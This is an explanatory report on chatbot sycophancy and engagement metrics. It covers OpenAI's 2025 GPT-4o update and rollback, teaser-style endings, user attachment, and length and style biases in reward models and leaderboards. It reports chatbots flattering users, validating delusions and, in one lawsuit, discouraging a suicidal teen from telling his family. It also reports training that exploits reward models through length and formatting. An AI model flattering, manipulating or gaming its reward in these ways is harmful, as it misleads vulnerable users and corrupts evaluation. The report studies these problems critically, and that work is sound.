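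About 63% of the original participants didn't complete the second survey, mostly because they had left the site used to recruit them. Intensive users and people who had reported higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but not for things they hadn't measured, such as a crisis between the surveys.

### Attachment and addiction

Long conversations and frequent use aren't enough to show that someone is addicted. A 2026 review of 12 studies found no proof of true attachment to chatbots or of behavioural addiction, which usually means that a person can't cut down on an activity even though it is harming them. To show addiction, researchers would have to find out whether people had tried to stop and whether chatbot use was harming them. The lack of proof doesn't rule out addiction, especially in a small minority of users.

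Some users describe their own experience as addiction. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction. Other users, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought affirming replies for emotional support.

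Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for 73 terms related to sycophancy and estimated how common each theme was by matching words, so the 1.4% isn't an estimate of how many users feel addicted. People who are annoyed or worried are also more likely to post than people who haven't noticed anything.

### Estimating how common the behaviour is

Moore and colleagues recruited participants partly through a support group and journalists, and they left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Their sample can show that chatbots encouraged delusions and how those conversations developed, but not what share of all users have such conversations. It also can't show which chatbot behaviour made the difference, because it has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, many of whom may also have received constant praise.

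AI judges make it possible to read hundreds of thousands of messages, but their errors can distort the totals. Moore and colleagues used randomly chosen messages in 280 of their validation checks. The judge applied the label in 49 of these checks, and a majority of the human reviewers applied it in 25, including 19 where the judge had also applied it. The judge's count was therefore almost twice the reviewers'.

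The problem is worse for rare behaviour. Suppose one message in 1,000 encourages self-harm, and a judge catches every such message but wrongly flags 1% of the others. About ten of every eleven flagged messages would be false alarms. Comparisons between models are more reliable if the judge makes the same errors with all of them, but Isley and colleagues' results show that a model can receive a worse score merely for being more receptive.

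Researchers can correct an estimated rate by having people check random samples of both flagged and unflagged messages. To apply the result to all users, they would also need a random sample of conversations from the whole product, and the companies control access to those.

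## Company records: ChatGPT updates in 2025 and 2026

Chat logs don't show why a company released one version of a chatbot instead of another. The best-documented decision of this kind is OpenAI's release of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. OpenAI published its own account on 2 May. Much of the internal detail comes from a New York Times investigation later that year, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval. Others asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, and several of the most important claims come from them.

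### Return visits as a yardstick

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. OpenAI later bought that company. Turley said the tracking was controversial at first because staff were used to judging their work by how impressive a demonstration was. By April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team.

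OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at return visits "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to", although flattery can also bring people back.

### The extra reward signal

The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback from users, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it alone. One was the reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had a sensible rationale, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

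OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can happen even if nobody alters the primary signal. In the would-be baker example, the flattering reply scored higher overall when predicted approval counted as much as accuracy, although neither reply's accuracy score had changed.

Thumbs ratings may be especially easy to exploit. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, an essay from the week after the rollback, Lambert (2025) suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the ratings and that the chatbot learned to exploit it. He writes that people press thumbs-down in frustration, but it is less obvious who regularly presses thumbs-up. He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply. With thumbs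 ratings, the same person always does both, whereas a paid annotator can judge the reply to someone else's prompt.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says each of the changes "may have played a part". It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to the heavy weight given to conversations that users liked. OpenAI's account doesn't mention retraining the update without the thumbs signal, which would have separated that signal's effect from those of the other changes. The signal is the most likely main cause, but the published evidence doesn't prove it.

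### How HH won

Engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They gave these to some users in A/B tests. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the responses of a version staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI also said that the people who tried the update seemed to like it. It lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but doesn't mention daily returns. Neither OpenAI nor the Times says how much more likely users were to return.

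Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did a "vibe check" on HH. A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off to them because it did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI gives a milder account. It says that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that some were more concerned about tone and style, and that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem on Slack without recording it as a test result. But if the unnamed employees are right, managers overruled a specific and accurate diagnosis, rather than the vague unease OpenAI describes.

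OpenAI's launch process had no formal test for sycophancy, although the company's written rules discouraged it. Such a test might have settled the matter. Anthropic, a rival, had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether testers' subjective impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". This admission is strong evidence that measures of user approval decided the launch, because it doesn't reflect well on the company. Only the claim that HH also did better on return visits depends on unnamed employees.

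Lambert thinks the flattering model was an honest mistake, though many of his peers suspected that OpenAI had done it on purpose. OpenAI had many measurements that looked good and only a feeling that something was wrong, and researchers learn to trust measurements. He reports that the people who train model behaviour at the leading companies aren't thinking about retention at all, and he points out that longer use raises OpenAI's computing costs.

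His evidence comes from private conversations, and he wrote six months before the Times described how the product team used return rates. The two accounts are compatible. The people training a model may only be trying to improve its personality, while the people choosing between the finished versions look at how many users come back. They can then choose a flattering version even if nobody wanted flattery.

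### A rollback to another sycophantic version

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In its *Model Release Notes*, the company called the changes to the model's responses subtle and said they made the model "more proactive". Users immediately complained of absurd praise. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

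Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI had released that version, which staff called GG, in late March and described it as more intuitive and slightly more concise, with fewer emojis.

OpenAI publicly described GG as more balanced than HH. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further than GG because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. They don't say who gave them this reason. The rollback therefore returned hundreds of millions of people to a version that was less sycophantic than HH but still had the problem.

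GG's flattery may also help explain why HH passed. An A/B test normally compares a new version with the current one. If the current version is already sycophantic, a somewhat more sycophantic candidate will look like a small change, and a series of small changes can add up to a large one.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. How much this change helps depends on how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction. If it uses return visits, HH might well have passed again, since the four employees say people came back to it more. OpenAI's later promise to block launches over behavioural problems, even when A/B results look good, would have been more likely to stop HH.

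### GPT-5 and the "Code Orange"

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated users less than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking. In October, the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on the month-long trial also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises. GPT-5 still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

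Some users disliked GPT-5 because they found it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* reported that OpenAI soon made the model warmer. On 15 August, Altman wrote that most users should like it better soon, and that the real solution was to let people customise ChatGPT's style.

By mid-October 2025 Sam Altman was saying that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some restrictions. Users could choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and he said adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations. But in March 2026 OpenAI told VentureBeat that its new model didn't support adult content and that the company had no date for adding it.

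The complaints put OpenAI in a difficult position, because it had made a model safer partly by removing something some people enjoyed. But the users who complained weren't a random sample, and their complaints don't prove that they wanted flattery back. An honest model can also be brusque, and people can reasonably object to that.

In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told the Times that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

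If the four employees are right, OpenAI treated its number of daily users as a target with a deadline, as well as a sign that the product was useful. The message also attributed the shortfall partly to a model that OpenAI had made less validating for safety reasons. This gave staff a motive to reverse some of that change, but it doesn't show that they did. A company can also increase daily users by 5% through faster replies, new features or advertising. Hill and Valentino-DeVries date the message only to October, so it may have come before or after Altman's announcement about personalities.

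OpenAI's release notes for the following year don't show a steady drift towards flattery.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change to its manner |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer refusals, caveats and moralising openings |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teaser-style phrases |
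| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long or bullet-heavy replies |
| 29 October | GPT-6 | More concise and less flattering |

Most of these changes make ChatGPT more restrained. OpenAI attributed the 3 March update to feedback from users, who had complained that GPT-5.2 Instant was preachy and presumed too much about their feelings, with phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." This shows that acting on feedback doesn't always make a model praise users more. But it may have done some harm here too. VentureBeat reported that the new model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant in OpenAI's safety tests on sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI said those results could change after launch, and the drop might have had nothing to do with the change in tone.

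The October update, listed in Releasebot's collection of the company's announcements, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, shows that OpenAI was still trying to reduce flattery 18 months after the rollback. The update covered people on the Free and Go plans and those who hadn't signed in. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans got it only in the model that takes over once they reach their message limit. The announcement gives no reason for the difference. None of the notes in the table reports how a change affected return visits or daily use, so they can't show whether OpenAI gave up any engagement to make it.

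### Teaser-style endings

A teaser-style ending hints at something interesting that the user can see only by sending another message. On 16 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was reducing teaser-style phrases in GPT-5.3 Instant, such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". These phrases resemble the hint that kept people chatting longest after a goodbye in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, but ChatGPT used them at the end of ordinary answers.

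OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), published 13 days earlier, included an example of a teaser ending. Asked about the biggest baseball signing of the winter, the model ended its answer by offering to explain why the off-season "felt quieter than expected", which it called an interesting signal about the sport's next phase. The older model's answer, printed beside it, also closed with a teaser. OpenAI used the pair to show that the new model gave more current information, and didn't comment on the endings.

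Some offers of further help aren't teasers. When a chatbot writes "If you want, I can turn this into a shopping list", the user knows exactly what she would get and can ignore the offer without missing anything. The baseball answer is a teaser because it mentions a conclusion without giving it.

Some people on Twitter suspected that reinforcement learning had taught the models to do this. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a personal blog post by someone about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested that idea by running models without a system prompt. The author asked GPT-5 models 450 times "How can I rake my yard?", a question that often drew teasers on the ChatGPT website. None of the answers contained a teaser. Eight models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also gave 864 answers to a more general set of questions, and the author found no teasers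 in those either. An AI judge had flagged three, but the author read them and disagreed.

On the website itself, the raking question still produced teasers on 16 March but not on 17 March. Several models also seemed to start and stop producing teasers at the same time. The author concludes that one change to the system prompt probably caused the problem and another fixed it.

The test is good evidence that the models rarely write teasers without some prompting. None appeared in 450 attempts, so the true rate under those conditions is probably below 1%. The timing is weaker evidence, since it partly depends on when people posted complaints. Training may also have made the problem easier to trigger, as the author accepts. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.3 still offered to do extra work in 19.0% of its answers, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 70.6%. A few words in a system prompt might turn those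 offers into teasers.

Tracing the teasers to a system prompt wouldn't show whether engagement was the reason for them. Someone could have chosen the prompt because it did well in an A/B test, as Slingshot AI did with Ash, or could have asked for helpful suggestions and got teasers by accident. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement where the phrases came from or whether they had increased use. The episode shows that ChatGPT behaved in a way likely to prolong conversations and that OpenAI chose to reduce that behaviour, but it isn't evidence that an engagement target produced it.

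### An earlier case at Replika

OpenAI's staff argued about users' attachment to chatbots before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's language model. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told the Times that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexually charged exchanges were common. Replika then began charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, recalled distraught users writing on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety or suicidal tendencies.

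Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some staff thought letting Replika use the technology was risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger now says that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

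These people spoke under their own names, but they were recalling events from five years earlier. They describe a business decision to charge for conversations that some users had come to rely on, and the distress that followed. They don't say that Replika trained its companions to make users dependent. Nie and colleagues' account of Meta's character chatbots is better evidence of a link between an engagement measure and what a company released than anything published about Replika or OpenAI.

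### Linking a release to a harm

OpenAI's admission about HH shows why it released the update, but not whether the release hurt anyone. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical instructions in its last messages.

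HH can't explain all of this, because it was live for only a few days. Altman and other executives had begun receiving strange emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them, and Raine's conversations about suicide also began that month. GG, which was in use for much longer, is a more plausible contributor to some of the later cases. Failures that have little to do with flattery are also more plausible contributors. After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A family's claims in a lawsuit are allegations, which a court may or may not accept.

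The number of cases doesn't give a rate, since reporters found them individually and some people among hundreds of millions would have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI published estimates based on a sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5. About 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, and 0.15%, or 1.2 million, showed possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Mental health professionals told the Times that the company may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people could be prone to delusional thinking.

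Those estimates describe the condition of ChatGPT users without showing whether ChatGPT caused it, and they cover only the period after OpenAI made its default model less validating. In the spring of 2025, the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, but it ran an A/B test that gave HH to only some users. If it kept those conversations, it could compare how often signs of distress appeared in each group, though the test may have been too small and too short to detect rare harms.

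## Ratings and leaderboards: why answers grow long and decorated

Side-by-side comparisons of answers, which OpenAI checks before a launch, are also used to train reward models and to rank models on public leaderboards. These comparisons are prone to length bias, meaning that human and automated judges tend to prefer the longer of two equally good answers.

### From a slight preference to a long answer

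The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns choices between pairs into scores. With a term for length, it becomes:

P(answer 1 wins) = σ(q₁ − q₂ + γ × (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))

Here q is an answer's quality, ℓ is its length in standard deviations, and γ is how strongly judges favour length. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability, with zero giving 50%.

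If two answers are equally good, γ is 0.4 and the first answer is one standard deviation longer, the first wins with probability σ(0.4), or about 60%. Leaderboards usually use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, the extra length is worth 400 × log₁₀(e^0.4), or roughly 69 points.

Engineers train a reward model so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts which one people chose. The data doesn't distinguish votes for length from votes for quality, so the score reflects both. Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the preference for length. Judges in the example chose the longer answer only 60% of the time, but it always scores higher, so a chatbot that maximises the score will write the longer answer every time.

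In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much answer length mattered in early preference training. They trained Llama-7B, a small Meta model, on three sets of comparisons.

| Source of the comparisons | How often the preferred answer was longer | Correlation between reward and length | Average length before and after training, in tokens | Share of reward gain due to length |
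|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of answers to general questions | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 98% |
| Upvotes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 47% |
| AI-generated dialogues | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 73% |

Human raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, yet the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. The model learned very little from most comparisons, and in most of those it learned easily, the longer answer had won. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually favoured the longer answer.

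To calculate the last column, the researchers grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and measured how much the reward rose within each band. They attributed the rest of the gain to length. The 98% figure is shaky because training more than doubled the length of those answers, leaving few bands with answers from both before and after. In a more restrained training run, with more overlap, the share was still about 85%.

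Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On the general questions, the resulting model beat the original in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the model trained with the reward model. On the other two datasets, the length rule did one percentage point better than the reward model.

The AI judges that made these comparisons may have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the result. The longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of comparisons on the general questions, even though those answers were longer than the ones the length rule produced. The researchers suspect that a penalty for straying too far from the original model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive. Rewarding length alone may therefore have improved the answers somewhat.

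Reward models can learn to score decorated answers higher in the same way. *From Lists to Emojis* found this bias towards lists, links, bold text and emojis, and found that biased examples could cause a significant bias even when they made up less than 1% of the training data.

### Correcting the rankings

AlpacaEval is an automated leaderboard from 2023. An AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo and reports how often the model wins. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length could distort this win rate. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself by definition. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when the researchers told it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

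To correct for length, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate, which estimates how the model would have done if its answers had been as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts.

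The rankings changed too. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, moved up 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. The biggest falls were among open models trained on preferences, which suggests their developers had exploited the judge's bias, knowingly or not.

The corrected rankings also agreed more closely with those of Chatbot Arena, where people judge the answers. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If it is real, the AI judge had been giving length more weight than people did.

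Correcting for length creates a new way to cheat. A developer could shorten a model's answers to questions it handles badly, so that the regression would attribute the poor results to brevity and adjust the model's score upward. Dubois and colleagues slightly limited the length term so that the regression would attribute poor results to the model first.

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, then Arena) lets visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that ran the site, introduced "style control", which adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, for length, headings, lists and bold text. Each term is the difference between the two answers' counts divided by their total, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens than between answers of 520 and 500.

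Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as in the example above, an answer one unit longer than an equally good one would win about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

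Style control moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

In April 2025 LMArena added tone and emojis to its analysis. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that the coefficient for length was still 0.238 and the one for emojis was almost exactly zero. A very positive tone helped a little and a neutral one hurt a little. An emoji-filled answer may therefore win because it is long and cheerful, not because of the emojis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure doesn't adjust for length or quality.

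Style control was still the default for the text leaderboard in October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Style control corrects only the ranking, so a company that trains a reward model on the raw votes will still pass the voters' preference for length on to its chatbot.

### The Llama 4 entry

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, a version of its Maverick model ranked second on LMArena. This version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was different from the one people could download. LMArena responded to complaints by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for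 human preference".

Meta said it experimented with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that the name included "experimental", but readers weren't told that the result didn't apply to the model they could download.

With style control, the experimental version dropped from second to fifth. The downloadable version, which LMArena added a few days later, ranked 32nd. So length and formatting, as LMArena measures them, seem to explain only a small part of the gap between the two versions. Tone may explain some of the rest, and the experimental version may have been better at conversation. The Decoder noted that models' scores were often very close, so the gap in rank also exaggerates the difference in quality.

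The dispute widened when Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified 27 versions that Meta had tested privately on the site before the release. They argued that testing many versions and publishing only the best score inflates a company's result. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimated the inflation at only about 11 Elo points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new votes came in. LMArena argued that any substantial gain must come from a better model. But it agreed that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

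LMArena's answer accounts for luck but not for voters' tastes. The version that voters like best out of 27 may be the longest or most cheerful, and new votes from people with the same tastes would confirm its high score. In the worked example, one standard deviation of extra length added 69 points, over six times LMArena's estimate for luck.

### Whether the bias persists

People still preferred longer replies in late 2025. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a leaderboard on which people compare two replies in the middle of their own conversations. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a reply 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, lost 20% and tied the rest. Adjusting the rankings for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

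A gap of 2,000 tokens is well over a thousand words, so these figures describe extreme cases. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined a set of human preferences and found a consistent bias towards longer answers, but the preferred answers were only slightly longer on average, and length alone was a poor predictor of which answer people would choose.

AI judges favour length too, and companies increasingly use them in place of people. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026) compared medical answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, controlling for which model wrote them and the order they appeared in. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. In longer medical conversations, the difference reached 3 places. The study doesn't establish how much of this difference arose because the longer answers were better.

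The preference for long, decorated answers varies by task. In commercial test data from Fronset's *Answer Length Sways Judges, and the Direction Depends on the Task*, AI judges tended to pick longer summaries but shorter translations. LMArena also found that style had different effects on its web search leaderboard. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that it returned to the ordinary formula for that leaderboard while it studied those effects.

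Chatbots vary widely in how wordy they are. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested 76 models on 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. Some were simple factual questions, some asked for a single line of code, and others were too vague to answer, such as "help". For each prompt, they wrote the shortest reply that was still correct and clear, then counted how many more characters each model used. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered in one word, while DeepSeek-V3.2 added four bullet points and a closing remark that Jupiter was the "undisputed king" of the planets.

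GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the most concise model overall, with a typical excess of 23 characters. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had an excess of 87, mostly because it wrote long replies to vague prompts. On factual questions it added only about 50 characters, or roughly ten words. Newer models tended to be wordier, but the correlation with release date was just 0.21 across 57 models, which could be chance. The test also ran without the system prompts used in consumer products, which can lengthen or shorten a chatbot's replies.

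Lawyers' questions call for longer answers, but models write more than they need to here too. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), experts' answers averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged about 2,320. Most of the extra text was headings, background and step-by-step discussion of undisputed points. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with answers of about 990 words, nearly twice the experts' average, so a strong model doesn't need to write as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

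These studies measure how long answers are but don't trace the cause. A company may have trained its model on votes for long answers, or on examples that explain everything. Some chatbots are much more concise than others of similar ability, so the others' verbosity probably results from training choices that companies could change.

### When a longer answer is better

People often have good reason to prefer long answers. Including a warning about alcohol in an answer about a medicine makes the answer longer and better. *Legal Research Bench* found that models that wrote longer answers also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, but suggests this is because more capable models happen to write more.

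Style can have value of its own. A textbook chapter on preference training published by Manning argues that users gain something if training makes a chatbot more fun to use. That is a fair point about conversation, but a fun answer can still be wrong. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short, and *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges prioritised style over factual accuracy and safety.

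Style control and length-controlled AlpacaEval try to separate useful detail from padding by estimating statistically how two answers would compare if they were equally long. But, as LMSYS acknowledges, something else may make an answer both longer and better. For example, an answer may set out the steps of a calculation. The regression may attribute some of that improvement to length and so penalise a model for showing its working.

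Another approach is to vary the length of a correct answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses school mathematics problems, which can be answered correctly in almost no words or in hundreds. It counts a reward model as biased only if wordiness leads the model to prefer a wrong answer. This cleanly tests for one serious error, but it can't measure how much explanation a pupil would find useful.

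Borisov and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing questions that clearly need only a short reply. Their results therefore don't apply to requests for advice or teaching, where the right length is a matter of judgement. They also didn't check whether the replies were correct, because they assumed almost any model could answer such easy questions.

*BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models against human votes. From 140,000 votes released by LMArena, it selects pairs in which the voter rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer than the other and had at least as much formatting. A reward model passes if it scores the voter's choice higher. Because the shorter answer won in every pair, a reward model that always favoured shorter answers would get full marks, so the test is useful only alongside others that penalise excessive brevity.

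A more direct test would be to show voters the same answer either with or without padding, at random. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

### Penalising length

A company can also subtract points during training for the length of the answer the user reads. If a reward model adds 0.4 points for each standard deviation of length, a penalty of 0.4 cancels the bias. But suppose the company sets the penalty at 0.7, and a warning about alcohol adds 0.2 points of quality and one standard deviation of length. Including the warning changes the score by 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.7, or −0.1, so training favours leaving it out. Because the preference for length varies between tasks, a penalty that is right for casual questions may be too high or too low for medical ones.

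Singhal and colleagues tried such a penalty on their three datasets. Training failed on two of them, and the reward didn't rise. On the third, the dialogues, the average answer fell from 94 tokens to 72, but AI judges preferred the penalised model's answers to the ordinary trained model's only 44% of the time. Those judges may have marked answers down for being short, so the true loss in quality could be smaller.

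Correcting the data before training the reward model gave mixed results. The researchers removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On general questions, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On the technical forum, it fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the chatbot trained with that reward model improved. Its answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and judges preferred them 57% of the time. For the dialogues, the reward model still favoured longer answers almost as strongly as before, so the bias doesn't come only from an imbalance in the data.

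A different change to the data worked better for the reward models. The researchers added comparisons between an answer to the question and an answer to an unrelated question, to train the reward models to favour relevance. The correlation with length fell on all three datasets, for example from 0.72 to 0.35 on general questions, with no loss of accuracy. Chatbots trained with these reward models still wrote longer answers than the original model.

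*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews later attempts and finds similar problems. Two methods that weakened the link between reward and length also made reward models less accurate overall, and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. The paper also argues that correcting one bias redirects training towards others. A chatbot that can no longer gain points by writing more may gain them by using bold text, or by agreeing with the user, which people also tend to reward. A company that penalises length therefore needs to check whether its chatbot has become more flattering, as well as whether its answers are shorter.

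## Response speed as a target

Shorter output is also faster, because a language model produces text one token at a time. Speed is useful when, for example, someone asks which team has won the most Super Bowls. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe an April 2026 feature that answers such questions faster when ChatGPT already has a confident answer.

Harder questions can take minutes, because reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, mostly out of the user's sight. The user notices the wait immediately but may never learn that a faster answer was wrong. A company's latency measurements also record the wait but not whether the answer was right.

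### The cost of a second

In another test on Chai, the companion app that trained a reward model to keep people talking, Irvine and colleagues artificially delayed replies. Adding one second shortened conversations by 3.01%, and adding two seconds shortened them by 6.10%. The paper reports no margin of error for either figure. Its other tests of this kind were typically uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points, so the effect is probably real, but its exact size is less certain.

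Choosing the best of eight candidate replies instead of four made conversations 6.90% longer, but on Chai's figures, a little over two seconds of extra delay would cancel that gain. A company looking only at conversation length would then see no reason to pay for the better replies.

A slower chatbot can get fewer messages even if its users are just as happy and stay just as long. If a user has ten minutes on a bus and each exchange takes 32 seconds, including her own reading and typing, she gets through 18.75 exchanges on average. If each exchange takes one second longer, she gets through 3.0% fewer, and with two extra seconds 5.9% fewer, which is very close to what Chai measured.

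Counting messages also penalises a slow answer that solves the user's problem. A programmer who gets working code after a minute's wait may send one message and leave, while three quick attempts that fail would produce at least three messages. Chai's test involved casual chat and delays of a second or two, so it can't show how people respond to a wait of several minutes for something they need.

### ChatGPT's router

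When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Few people had been choosing the slower models themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites Sam Altman's figures from shortly after the launch, which showed that the use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

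On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. From then on, GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, answered their questions unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI said the purpose was "to maximize choice".

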